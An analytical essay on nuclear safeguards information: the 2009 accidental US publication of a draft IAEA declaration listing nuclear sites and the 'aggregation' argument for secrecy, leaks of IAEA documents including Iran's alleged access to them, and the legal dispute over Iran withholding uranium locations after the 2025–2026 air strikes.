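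Officials later said that most of the document's contents were already public but that it was still too sensitive to publish. Their reason was aggregation, which means compiling facts that are each harmless or public into a collection more sensitive than its parts. The case is a useful test of that idea because two sets of investigators recorded how the release happened. There is much less evidence about other leaks, including those Iran complains of.

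### How a list can be more sensitive than its entries

An attacker could find many American nuclear sites with a search engine. A complete list would still save work, and it might include small sites the attacker had never heard of. It would also help the attacker compare sites and look for a weak one. If public sources are old or disagree, an official list would show which is right.

How much a disclosed list of sites matters depends on who reads it. Suppose a list covers 300 sites, and finding and checking each one would otherwise take an hour. The list saves 300 hours, or about two months of full-time work. A foreign intelligence service would hardly notice the saving and may have made its own list years ago. The saving would matter more to a small group of thieves, but they need only one target, and the best-known sites are easy to find anyway. The list is therefore most useful to someone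 who wants to choose the easiest target from many.

Tim Haake, a retired American general, told The Washington Times (2009) something similar when the news broke. He said that people had always known about some of the larger sites, and that he worried more about the smaller ones and about outsiders who might approach their employees. An unnamed Pentagon official told the newspaper that much of the information was available elsewhere, but that "one should be cautious when it is placed in the aggregate".

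### How the draft came to be published

American law required the president to send Congress the draft declaration 60 days before sending it to the IAEA. The Department of Energy, the NRC and the Department of Commerce gathered the information, and each handled its own part carefully. According to GAO, the Department of Energy marked every page it supplied "Official Use Only", an American label for unclassified information meant only for people who need it. NRC staff carried their data to Commerce by hand on a disc.

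Those labels disappeared when Commerce combined the parts. The IAEA had supplied the software, which automatically stamped the agency's highest marking, "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", at the top of the pages. That marking has no legal force in the United States, but Commerce officials said they could not add an American one with the software and would have had to print, stamp and rescan every page.

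The agencies also wanted Congress to see exactly what the IAEA would receive, although the law did not require an identical copy. They assumed nobody would publish the draft. The only American labels in the document were next to two diagrams.

The State Department does not use the label "Official Use Only", so it then asked the White House to treat the draft as "Sensitive but Unclassified". The covering message to Congress, signed by Obama (2009), gave both this label and the IAEA's. It also said the information was exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, which it cited only as "section 552 of title 5, United States Code". The exemption allows the government to refuse a request for the document, but nothing in the message forbade anyone to print it.

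Congressional officials could hardly have known every label in use. According to a presidential memorandum that same month, federal agencies used more than 107 markings for sensitive unclassified information and over 130 ways of labelling or handling it.

The delivery route added to the confusion. When Congress must not print a document, the National Security Council, the president's security staff, normally sends it directly to committee staff with security clearances. It gave this one to the White House clerks, who carry only unclassified documents, and included no handling instructions. The House Parliamentarian, an adviser on procedure, read the one-page message but not the draft declaration. He took "unclassified" to mean that the House could publish the draft, and ordered it printed.

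One official, the clerk responsible for sending the draft to the printers, found the markings confusing, locked the document in a safe and asked for advice. A colleague told her she could print it because it was unclassified. The House security director suggested that she ask the IAEA and the White House. An IAEA official in New York told her, correctly, that each state decides whether to publish its own information. She and the White House clerks later disagreed about what they had told her. She sent the draft to the printers on 6 May. GAO praised her for doing everything in her power to get it right.

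The printers had until seven the next morning to print the declaration. The printing office's own inspector general found no wrongdoing by its staff (Ogden 2009, *Publication of House Document 111-37 on U.S. Nuclear Sites*). The House could send the office 100 to 200 jobs a day, and one employee remembered only three or four sensitive documents in ten years. Staff scanned the declaration and checked its page numbers and format, but nobody questioned the "Highly Confidential" marking at the top of nearly every page.

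Several of these people were careful, but nobody clearly had the job of deciding whether the public should see the document. The agencies that knew what was in it assumed the question would never come up, and the decision fell to people who did not know.

Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists (2009), found the draft and republished it on 1 June. The next day a Commerce Department lawyer demanded that the printing office take the draft down. The office replied that only the House could order its removal, and the House clerk soon gave that order.

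By then it was too late to recover every copy. The printing office had printed more than 900 copies and had about 670 in a safe by December. FAS put the number of downloads in the tens of thousands. It is unclear how long the draft was online, because the office deleted the file and had kept no record of when it was posted. GAO gives the posting date as 7 May, but Aftergood told reporters it was 22 May, so the draft was public for between 11 and 26 days.

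GAO thought it would have been simple to add one clear sentence to the president's message. The State Department has since added one, telling Congress that none of the documents "should be printed, posted on any website, or otherwise made publicly available". NRC (2010) told Congress that the agencies had also agreed to put both the IAEA marking and "Official Use Only" on future drafts. They never completed the formal agreement on handling that GAO had recommended.

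### What the agencies said about the damage

Officials from the Department of Energy, the NRC and Commerce told GAO that the release did not appear to have damaged national security. The draft covered only civilian activities, and most of the nuclear information in it was already on government websites or in other public documents.

The Department of Energy asked its laboratories to review their security and decided not to strengthen it anywhere. The NRC notified the companies on the list, and only one plant's operators expressed concern, because of the plant's pool of used fuel. The plant's location was already public, and satellite images showed the building. After a review, the operators left their security procedures unchanged.

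The same officials insisted that the draft was sensitive as a compilation and that nobody should have posted it. Their statements are consistent, because publishing a document can increase the risk of an attack even if no attack follows.

But the evidence for the finding of no damage is weaker than it seems, because none of the agencies formally assessed the effects of the release. They said this was unnecessary because they had already checked that the draft contained nothing classified and nothing of "direct national security significance". At the Department of Energy's laboratories, managers had certified an assessment of what would happen if the IAEA received the information. That is an easier test to pass than one for publication, since the IAEA promises to keep what it receives confidential. The agencies judging the damage were also among those that GAO held partly responsible for the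 release.

The absence of an attack is also weak evidence that the leak did no harm. Suppose the chance of an attack on any of the listed sites was 1 in 1,000 per year, and the leak doubled it. The chance of six months without an attack would fall only from 99.95% to 99.9%. GAO finished its work in November 2009, about six months after the posting, so it would almost certainly have found no attack whether or not the leak had doubled the risk.

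Some of the draft's contents were also sensitive on their own, so the case does not isolate the effect of aggregation. For some companies, the draft gave actual yearly production, while public sources gave only the amount the company's licence allowed. It also included details of where one government site stored HEU, which the Department of Energy considered sensitive, though it said that information about the storage area was already public. If somebody had used the draft to plan a theft, investigators would have struggled to tell whether the whole list had helped or only the page with the storage details.

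Besides theft, staff at the Departments of Energy and State feared that other countries would look for gaps in the declaration and press the IAEA to inspect American plants more thoroughly, leaving inspectors less time for countries such as Iran and Syria. According to FAS, an official with the rank of ambassador worried that other governments would see how cursory the American declaration was and start submitting cursory ones themselves.

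The diplomatic harm may have been real, but it came from other governments learning how thorough the declaration was, which they had a fair interest in knowing. The argument that facts harmless on their own become dangerous together can easily be used to justify this kind of secrecy too, because nobody has to identify a particular dangerous fact.

### Aftergood and Albright

David Albright, a former nuclear inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, thought the government should not have released the draft. He objected mainly to "a few places" where it showed which rooms held weapons-usable material. In PBS News Hour's *List of U.S. Nuclear Sites Mistakenly Released on Web* (2009), he compared this to telling a thief where a vault is in your house.

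Aftergood agreed that somebody had made a mistake, but in Dark Reading's *Government Accidently Posts Sensitive Nuclear Documents Online* he called the release a "net plus" for public policy. He told The Washington Times that anyone who wanted to could compile such a list. He thought the information belonged in the public domain because none of the sites was secret and all had some security.

Albright and Aftergood disagreed less than this suggests. Albright said the release was "probably not that dangerous", and Ploughshares, a foundation that funded both their organisations, quotes him calling it more embarrassing than dangerous. He was worried about a few pages, while Aftergood was mostly defending the list. The government could have met much of Albright's objection by removing the storage details and publishing the rest, including the list.

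Albright and Aftergood also disagreed about whether the release was legal. Albright said it was illegal, or at least might be. Aftergood replied that no law prohibited it, because the draft contained no classified information and was only exempt from *mandatory* disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. He seems to have been right, since GAO also describes the legal protection as an exemption from that act.

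After GAO published its findings, Aftergood went further and argued that a document that does no harm when it becomes public "is not sensitive in any meaningful sense of the word". This is too strong, because officials have to decide whether to release a document before they know if it will do harm.

His complaint that GAO endorsed the "sensitive" label is stronger, because GAO barely explained how a list of mostly public sites would help anyone attack one. Officials said that such a list could be "potentially problematic" if people with bad intentions got hold of it, but that is also true of ordinary public documents such as road maps. Their most concrete examples were the diagrams, which are a reason to protect particular pages rather than the whole document.

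Aftergood described the aggregation problem when he told The New York Times that the draft was "a one-stop shop for information on U.S. nuclear programs". He later retracted the remark as glib and wrong, since the draft left out military programmes.

The IAEA told FAS that it had no objection to publication, even though its marking was on nearly every page. A state is free to publish its own information. A State Department official still asked FAS to take its copy down as a favour, while admitting that this would make no practical difference, and FAS agreed.

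The evidence suggests that aggregating the information added a little risk in this case, probably less than the few pages on storage did. A list that combined every location with up-to-date quantities would be riskier. NRC officials said the diagrams and information on NRC-licensed plants were unclassified because they did not specify the types and amounts of nuclear material held there.

### Other disclosures

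The other known or alleged disclosures differ greatly in how much evidence supports them.

| Disclosure | Status | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of Iraq's declaration | Established | Who leaked them |
| Theft from an IAEA server, 2012 | Established; the IAEA confirmed it | Whether the intruders saw more than they published |
| Iran's possession of confidential IAEA documents | The IAEA says it has conclusive evidence; Iran denies it | How Iran got them |
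| IAEA reports reaching the press early | Established | Who passes them on |
| The IAEA giving information to Iran's enemies | Iran alleges it | Whether any independent evidence exists |

In 2009 Aftergood knew of only one earlier case in which a country's declaration had become public. The Washington Times describes it only as a leak of parts of Iraq's declaration under Saddam Hussein. The declaration was probably the roughly 12,000-page one that Iraq gave UN inspectors and the IAEA in December 2002. A German newspaper soon published the names of foreign companies that had supplied Iraq's weapons programmes.

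That leak embarrassed the suppliers, but a list of companies is of little use to somebody planning to steal uranium. The leak is also a poor guide to ordinary safeguards, because the Security Council had demanded the declaration during a crisis, and the declaration covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles as well as nuclear activities.

In November 2012, a group calling itself Parastoo published contact details of more than a hundred experts who had worked with the IAEA and urged them to call for an investigation of Israel's nuclear activities. The agency confirmed that the details came from an old server, which it had already shut down. Yukiya Amano, the agency's head at the time, said he did not believe the intruders had taken sensitive safeguards information.

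A list of names does much less damage than an inventory of plutonium stores would, though it could help someone write convincing fake emails to the experts. The intruders also wanted publicity, whereas a government that broke into the same server to learn where another state kept its plutonium would not have announced it. We can therefore probably learn little about the most damaging intrusions from the public cases.

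### Iran's copies of IAEA documents

The most serious known loss of IAEA information seems to have helped an inspected state rather than a thief. On 31 May 2025 the agency told its members it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. The agency warned that this could undermine its work in Iran, according to *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV.

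Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, add that the documents included questions inspectors planned to ask on upcoming visits. They note that the agency did not explain how Iran had obtained the documents.

Iran denied the accusation within days. In the note of 3 June that the IAEA circulated to its members, Iran called the wording "slanderous", said the agency had presented no proof, and demanded that it withdraw the claim.

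Three years earlier, the journalists Norman and Rasmussen (2022) had described a similar case in *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes*. They reported that Iranian officials had obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006. The officials wrote notes on them and discussed how to respond to the agency's investigations, including by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived. The officials said they got the reports through "intelligence methods".

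The 2022 evidence came from Israel, an adversary of Iran. According to The Times of Israel's *Iran said to have utilized confidential IAEA papers*, the papers were in a large archive that Israel had taken from Iran. Israel then released a set of them, while its prime minister, Naftali Bennett, warned that Iran was still lying (Crisis Group, 2022). Israel had an obvious interest in the story and chose which pages to release.

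The IAEA's finding makes the story more credible, but the finding may not be fully independent. Albright and colleagues write that the agency has the entire archive that Israel seized, so some of its evidence could come from there. The agency can at least compare any copies with its own originals, which is a good check against forgery. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2025 that the matter dated back "a few years", which could mean the same documents or a later batch.

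Grossi was also asked whether these were Iranian papers that Israel had seized and given to the agency. He said no and mentioned documents from member states and the agency's own assessments. If Iran had those, it may have learned what other governments knew about its nuclear work, and perhaps guessed who had told them.

The harm is easier to follow here than in the other cases. An inspector who asks an unexpected question may get an honest or confused answer, but a government that has read the question beforehand can agree on a story, prepare supporting documents and tell its employees what to say. The Iranian notes, if genuine, show officials planning to do this.

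It is harder to show how much the stolen reports helped Iran. According to Albright and colleagues, Iran cleaned up Lavisan-Shian, a former headquarters of its weapons programme, so thoroughly in late 2003 and early 2004 that inspectors could not take useful samples. But Iran probably did most of that work before it had the reports.

Iran also cleaned up a secret uranium plant at Varamin in 2004, but inspectors still found man-made uranium particles there in 2020. Knowing the questions in advance seems to help more with inventing a story than with removing physical traces.

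This case also shows how long successful spying can stay hidden. Iran had obtained the reports by 2006, but the public learned about it in 2022, and only because another country had stolen Iran's own files. Without that theft, anyone reviewing the IAEA's record would have missed this leak.

### Iran's claims about leaks and attacks

Iran says it too is a victim of leaks. Its officials have made several accusations since 2025, and these are easy to confuse because many concern Israel or the press.

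In much of the June 2025 note, Iran complained that the IAEA had relied on documents from Israel, which Iran accused of sabotage, threats of attack and the assassination of Iranian scientists. Iran also blamed sabotage for the uranium particles at two sites, saying that somebody had contaminated the sites on purpose. It did not claim that leaked safeguards data had made this possible.

That month, Iranian state media also published what they said were captured Israeli documents, and claimed these showed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed. No independent organisation seems to have authenticated the documents.

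In September 2026 Iran said the agency faced a credibility crisis because it had failed to respond to American and Israeli strikes on safeguarded plants, according to *Iran* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. That may be a fair grievance, but it is not evidence of a leak.

Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reported that in November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, directly accused Grossi of passing information to the country's enemies. Nine days later, Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026) quoted Iran's foreign ministry as saying that American and European pressure had caused repeated leaks of IAEA reports to the Western press. The ministry called this an intentional flaw in how the agency was run. Prensa Latina and Sputnik are Cuban and Russian state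 outlets repeating what Iranian officials said, so their reports add no independent evidence.

The complaint about the press is partly true. Reuters said that it had seen the confidential report of May 2025, and newspapers have obtained others within hours. The motive is much less clear, since governments with many different interests receive these reports and any of them could pass one on. The public also learned from a confidential IAEA document that Iran had some of the agency's confidential documents.

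No public evidence supports the charge that Grossi secretly gives information to Iran's enemies. The agency does not seem to have publicly answered the November accusation, but it did deny a breach of confidentiality over the Fordow pages that its inspectors took to Vienna by mistake. An attacker could also have received information lawfully as a member of the Board, as with the tunnels at Isfahan.

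The attackers had other ways to find their targets. Western intelligence discovered Fordow while it was still secret, according to Albright and colleagues, and Iran put the plant under safeguards only after its existence became public in 2009. Western intelligence therefore cannot have first learned its location from an IAEA declaration. A leak could have added later details, such as the plant's internal layout or how much uranium it held.

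Israel has also shown that it can get nuclear files directly from Iran. In 2018 it announced that its agents had taken what its prime minister called half a ton of documents. Iran's leaders seem to accept that their domestic security is weak. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's supreme leader Khamenei orders intelligence overhaul*, the speaker of parliament said the supreme leader had ordered changes after recent incidents exposed major gaps.

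In June 2025 Iran claimed a similar success, saying it had seized thousands of pages about Israel's nuclear programme, but it offered no evidence. According to The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*, Grossi told reporters that the material seemed to concern the Soreq research centre, which the IAEA inspects. The IAEA's inspections there do not show that the files came from the agency.

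Better evidence would be an attacker using a fact that existed only in the agency's files, such as an error that appeared in a declaration but not in the plant's own records. An investigator would need both the attacker's plans and the agency's access logs to establish this. Governments almost never release the plans for an air strike, and Iran is even less likely to see Israel's.

The agency has trouble proving its innocence for the same reason. Even if its logs record no improper access, a skilled intruder might have left no trace, and a government that received a report lawfully could have passed it on without using the agency's computers. A state that already distrusts the agency is unlikely to find the logs convincing.

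## Whether a state may withhold locations because it fears attack

A state that distrusts the IAEA and expects more air strikes may tell the agency less, as Iran has since June 2025. Iran has not reported what happened to the enriched uranium at its bombed plants, and it says that nobody can expect normal inspections while its attackers threaten to strike again. The agency replies that Iran is not allowed to suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

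The dispute arose over two days in June 2025. On 12 June, the day the Board found Iran in non-compliance, Iran told the agency it intended to set up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran named the company site that would house the plant and invited inspectors to read the design questionnaire there. The agency planned to visit on 13 June but cancelled after Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day.

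Also on 13 June, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Rafael Grossi, the head of the agency, that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied the same day that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material from a safeguarded plant to another location, and offered to work with Iran on this. He objected only to Iran moving its uranium without telling the agency.

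### The July law and the Cairo agreement

The United States bombed three of the sites on 22 June, and the attacks ended on 24 June. The agency had stopped all inspections, with Iran's agreement, when the attacks began, and it withdrew its inspectors from the country by the end of the month.

On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency until the Supreme National Security Council, the country's top security body, decided that certain conditions had been met. Inspectors had been staying away because of the danger. Now they also needed a political decision in Tehran before they could return.

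In August Iran proposed a new arrangement, but Grossi insisted on the existing agreement. They signed a compromise in Cairo on 9 September. The IAEA says the compromise covered all declared plants and material. Iran promised a report on the bombed plants and their uranium "at the earliest possible time". The agency would continue to give advance notice of inspections at undamaged plants, and experts from both sides would review how inspectors worked at each plant. Grossi said the agency had a duty to reconcile Iran's new law with its safeguards obligations (World Nuclear News, *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*).

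Within two days of signing the Cairo agreement, the agency gave notice of eleven inspections at undamaged facilities in Tehran and Isfahan, but Iran at first allowed only one, at a research reactor in Tehran. UN sanctions on Iran returned on 28 September at the request of France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Iran said it would suspend the agreement in response, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

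Access nevertheless improved for a while, and by 12 November inspectors had visited seven of the 13 undamaged facilities. Iran did not send the report on the bombed plants. On 20 November the Board adopted GOV/2025/71, the resolution in which it asked for the uranium's locations in every quarterly report, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

### The war of 2026 and the newest reports

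Even then, Iran kept letting inspectors into undamaged plants. By late February 2026 they had visited all of them except an unfinished power plant at Darkhovin, which held no nuclear material.

Meanwhile, both governments and the agency hardened their positions on the bombed plants. On 2 February Iran wrote that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that carrying them out would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". Grossi answered the next day that Article 3 of Iran's agreement requires Iran to cooperate, and that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats.

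The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and the IAEA stopped its inspections for a second time. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), dated 4 June, lists the damage the agency saw on satellite images. The strikes damaged the entrance buildings of the Natanz enrichment plant and a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor, and severely damaged a heavy water plant at Khondab.

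*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, says the two countries have launched no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a major strike and on whether the heavy water plant at Khondab, which the IAEA does not class as a nuclear facility, counts as a nuclear site.

| Period | Where inspectors gained access |
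|---|---|
| 13 June to 26 August 2025 | Nowhere |
| 27 August to 12 November 2025 | Bushehr and four undamaged facilities in Tehran |
| 13 November 2025 to 27 February 2026 | The other undamaged facilities, except Darkhovin |
| 28 February to 4 June 2026 | Bushehr |
| 5 June to 1 September 2026 | Nowhere |
| September to mid-November 2026 | Bushehr |

Inspectors have not entered any of the plants bombed in June 2025. Since the strikes of February 2026, the agency has also been unable to vouch for the undamaged plants other than Bushehr.

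After another report on 1 September, the Board voted on 9 September to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). China, Russia and Niger voted against. In the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four Western sponsors said the Board had put off this step since June 2025 to give Iran time. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) called the decision the first such referral of Iran in 20 years, but said new penalties were unlikely because China and Russia can veto them.

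The agency sent its newest report to member states on 13 November. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it still does not know the exact location of the plant Iran declared on 12 June 2025, or whether the plant contains nuclear material. Iran's foreign ministry said two days later that cooperation would not improve while the situation lasted, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026).

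### What the agency no longer knows

The agency has lost continuity of knowledge over the uranium at the bombed plants, so it cannot say how much uranium Iran has now, in what form or where. It estimates that Iran's whole stock of enriched uranium was 9,874.9 kg on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. It had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, and worked out the rest from what Iran had told it and from the plants' past operation.

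The stock of uranium enriched to 60% amounts to more than ten significant quantities of about 42 kg each (25 ÷ 0.60). The agency aims to check this stock every month, but by the November report it had been unable to do so for 17 months.

Inspectors may be able to recover some of this knowledge by measuring the uranium again if Iran presents it. But the bombs may have destroyed or buried part of the stock. If Iran said that 42 kg, enough for a weapon by the agency's planning figure, had been lost in a collapsed hall, inspectors might never be able to confirm it. Even full cooperation could therefore leave a serious gap in the accounts, and the gap probably becomes harder to close over time.

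The agency also cannot find the new plant at Isfahan, because the attacks began before its inspectors could read the questionnaire kept there. Diplomats told Reuters they believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, but a senior diplomat said its location was still unknown.

In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that the plant had been "subjected to" military attacks. If so, Israel or the United States has bombed a plant that the IAEA cannot find, and withholding its location from the agency may no longer protect it much.

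### Iran's argument and the attacks on declared sites

Iran has made its case in letters and speeches over more than a year. Its core seems to be this:

1. Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites that Iran had declared.
2. Declaring new locations would expose them to attack as well.
3. A state may protect its nuclear material.
4. Therefore Iran may withhold new locations until the threat ends.

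The attacks of June 2025, which nobody disputes, hit seven declared facilities that held nuclear material and a reactor under construction. In 1985 and 1990, the IAEA's General Conference, where all its members meet, adopted resolutions that describe an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities, or a threat against them, as a violation of the UN Charter, international law and the agency's Statute. Grossi reminded the Board of these resolutions on the first day of the bombing.

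These resolutions support Iran's complaint against its attackers but do little to justify its refusal to report. They are not treaties, and the passage Grossi quoted does not release an attacked state from its safeguards duties. The passage also covers only facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes", and the agency says it cannot give assurance that Iran's programme is exclusively peaceful. Israel and the United States could cite that doubt in their defence, although doubt about a plant's purpose hardly justifies bombing it.

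The pattern of the attacks also only weakly supports the idea that declaring a site puts it in danger. Of the 22 facilities Iran had declared, 13 escaped damage in June 2025. The attackers also hit buildings in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan where Iran made or tested centrifuge parts, although Iran had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021. The attackers may have learned about some of these buildings from older inspections, but shutting the agency out for four years did not prevent the attacks on them.

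### Whether a declaration would help an attacker

Iran has a better case when it argues about future attacks. In a November 2026 statement to member states, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, it said it had no solid guarantee that inspection results would not be used for further attacks, because the United States would learn them as a member of the Board. This is hard to deny, because GOV/2025/71 would require the agency to give the Board the location if inspectors found the uranium in a new tunnel.

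Promises of confidentiality do not answer this objection, because it does not depend on anyone leaking information. Iran also pointed out that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. A government that already knew where everything was would be unlikely to offer so much.

But the danger varies a great deal between the things Iran is withholding:

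| What Iran is withholding | What an attacker might learn |
|---|---|
| Any new storage place | A target it may not know about |
| The exact position of the new Isfahan plant | Little, if it has already bombed the plant; otherwise a new target |
| The state of Fordow and Natanz | Whether its bombs worked and whether to strike again |
| Accounts for undamaged plants | Updated quantities at places it already knows |

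A secret store would lose much of its protection once the Board knew its location. Reporting the damage at Fordow carries a subtler risk, because everyone knows where the plant is but may not know what survived inside. Iran has much less reason to withhold the nuclear material accounts of an undamaged research reactor that inspectors visited in the autumn of 2025.

The objection also concerns who reads the agency's reports, and the agency could receive a location without passing it to every government on the Board. Its safeguards agreement with Iran limits the Board to the information it needs. The agency's published reports do not mention Iran asking for a narrower distribution, but they describe only parts of its August 2025 draft. Even with a narrower distribution, Iran might refuse to give locations, since it has accused Grossi, without public evidence, of informing its enemies.

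### The right to protect material and the duty to report it

Physical protection is the state's responsibility, so Iran was entitled to take "special measures" on 13 June. It could move uranium out of a building that might be bombed, spread the containers among several stores, post more guards or seal a tunnel entrance with earth, all without the agency's permission.

The state's safeguards agreement required it to report such a move. Under the standard timetable, the deadline for reporting an ordinary transfer on 13 June would have been 30 July. After a bombing, the state probably also has to file a special report, normally within 72 hours.

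The other likely sources of an exception offer Iran little help. Article 6 of the physical protection convention limits what a state must disclose under that convention but does not change its safeguards duties. Some trade treaties let a party put its "essential security interests" first, and Iran's letter of February 2026 used similar language, but the model safeguards agreement has no such clause. Its provision for unusual circumstances limits access without ending verification.

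The NPT allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if its supreme interests are in danger. Iran has not withdrawn, and its foreign ministry told Xinhua that Iran would keep its commitments for as long as it remained a party. Most governments would probably prefer an Iran that withholds locations but stays in the treaty to one that leaves. Still, the treaty doesn't provide for a state to claim the protection of withdrawal while keeping the benefits of membership, as Iran is doing.

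So the first three steps of Iran's argument, even if true, justify guarding the uranium closely and asking the agency to handle its location with unusual care, but they do not justify withholding the location from the agency.

### Impossibility and changed circumstances

Iran also argues that the law of treaties excuses it. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, its ambassador to the agency, Najafi (2026), relied on three articles of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The convention covers treaties between states, which the IAEA is not. But the International Court of Justice has treated the rules on ending or suspending treaties as largely customary law, so they probably also apply to Iran's safeguards agreement.

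Article 31 requires a treaty to be read together with other relevant rules of international law. This could support reading the duty to admit inspectors in light of the duty to keep people safe, but a rule of interpretation cannot override a duty that the text states plainly.

Article 61, on impossibility, applies when something indispensable to carrying out a treaty has disappeared or been destroyed. If the loss is temporary, the state may only suspend the treaty while the loss lasts. An impossibility argument has some force for a collapsed enrichment hall that nobody can enter, but much less for the uranium, because Iran has not said it is gone.

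Article 62 concerns a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis for their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. Air strikes make inspections more dangerous, but Iran's task is still to count its material and report the result. The Court has also said that this plea should succeed only in exceptional cases.

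Najafi told the Board that Iran had not suspended its obligations but was "simply unable to perform them". This was surely true of inspections during the bombing, and the agency itself stopped them twice. The claim is less convincing for the months in between. Inspectors worked at Bushehr for three days in June 2026, although Iran had reported attacks on that site on four dates in March and April.

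The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany go further, saying in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the agency sees no current technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away from the bombed plants. That assessment covers rubble and radiation but not the risk of another air strike, which one of those four governments could order.

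Iran's argument that it cannot comply is weakest for the written report, because nobody has to enter a damaged building to write one. Iran may not know what lies under the rubble, but a special report requires only what the state knows, and Iran could usefully start by stating which halls it cannot reach. The Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna told the Board in November 2025 that this report was the "essential first step".

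Iran's own law makes its plea that cooperation is impossible harder to believe. Parliament voted to suspend cooperation, and in November 2025 Iran wrote that any cooperation depended on a decision by its security council, which implies that Iran could cooperate if the council approved.

The agency stopped inspecting first, as Najafi says, but Iran agreed to the pause, and the agency has been asking to return since the summer of 2025. The pause did not affect Iran's duty to send accounts.

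### The agency's reply and the charge of stonewalling

The agency's main reply is that an Iranian law cannot change an international agreement. In September 2025 Grossi called the safeguards agreement "the sole legally binding treaty" on the subject (UN News, 2025). Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supports him, because it forbids a state to use its domestic law to justify not carrying out a treaty.

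His statement that nobody can suspend the agreement "under any circumstances" is probably too strong legally, because the Vienna Convention allows suspension in rare cases. His firmness is easier to defend on practical grounds. Many states have hostile neighbours, and if the agency accepted fear of attack as an excuse from Iran, it would have trouble refusing the same excuse from a state that was building a bomb.

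The four Western governments accuse Iran of bad faith as well as breach. In September 2026 they told the Board that no state should be allowed to "stonewall" the agency, and in November they spoke of Iran's "stonewalling strategy". A statement by Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, gives the accusation some support. He told Fox News that Iran was willing to accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that Iran is more likely to be holding verification back for negotiations than to be unable to provide it.

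The record does not entirely fit the charge that Iran simply wanted to obstruct inspectors. Iran opened nearly all its undamaged plants between August 2025 and February 2026, and access collapsed only after the second round of strikes. A government intent only on obstruction would have had little reason to allow those visits. Najafi also says that the United States broke a memorandum signed in Islamabad in June 2026 and resumed its attacks three weeks later. If so, Iran had a new reason for caution that summer, when it admitted no inspectors.

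The accusers' position is also awkward. Inspectors had regular access to Iran's enrichment plants before the first strikes and were inside one on 11 June 2025. The United States helped to end that access by force and now sponsors resolutions demanding that Iran restore it. Iran still has a duty to report, but this sequence creates a bad incentive, because an attacker could bomb a safeguarded site, wait for the victim to stop cooperating, and then cite the lack of cooperation as grounds for more pressure or another attack.

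### Fear of attack and diversion look alike

A state hiding uranium to protect it from bombing would move it at night, tell few people, close the tunnel entrances and refuse to say where it went, and so would a state diverting it to a weapon. Satellite images of trucks near a tunnel cannot show which motive the state has, and it may have both.

Inspectors therefore learn little from a refusal alone. Suppose they think a recently bombed state has a 10% chance of diverting material. A diverting state would certainly refuse to reveal a new store, but an honest, frightened one might also have an 80% chance of refusing. After a refusal, the chance of diversion rises only to about 12%.

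Suppose the agency then proposed terms that removed most of the danger of attack, and only one in five of the honest states that had refused before would refuse again. If this state refused too, the chance of diversion would rise to about 41%. The figures are invented, but they show why inspectors should pay more attention to how a state responds to safer terms than to its first refusal.

Iran's behaviour is mixed evidence that it withholds information because it fears attack. It declared the new Isfahan plant voluntarily and agreed to an immediate visit, which suggests that it did not initially intend to hide the plant. It became secretive about the plant only after the bombing. But it has also withheld quantities and accounts that would not reveal any new location, and fear of attack explains this less well.

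Najafi objects that the agency has never reported the diversion of "one gram" in Iran. That is a fair reply to anyone who claims that diversion has been proved, but it is less reassuring than it was. The agency has had no access to the most important material since June 2025 and would be unlikely to notice if some of it disappeared.

### The compromises

The agency and Iran have tried several ways around the problem, including delaying the report. Under Iran's draft of August 2025, Iran would have had up to a month after the two sides finalised the new arrangement to report on the damaged plants. The two sides would then have negotiated over further cooperation. The Cairo agreement dropped that second negotiation but set no date for the report.

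A delay can protect a location if the threat passes or the material moves before anyone reads the report. But the IAEA estimates that a prepared state needs only one to three weeks to turn pure compounds of HEU into weapon parts. A delay long enough to protect the material from attack would probably also give the state time to build a bomb. Iran has sent no report at all, so even a report delayed by a month would have been far better.

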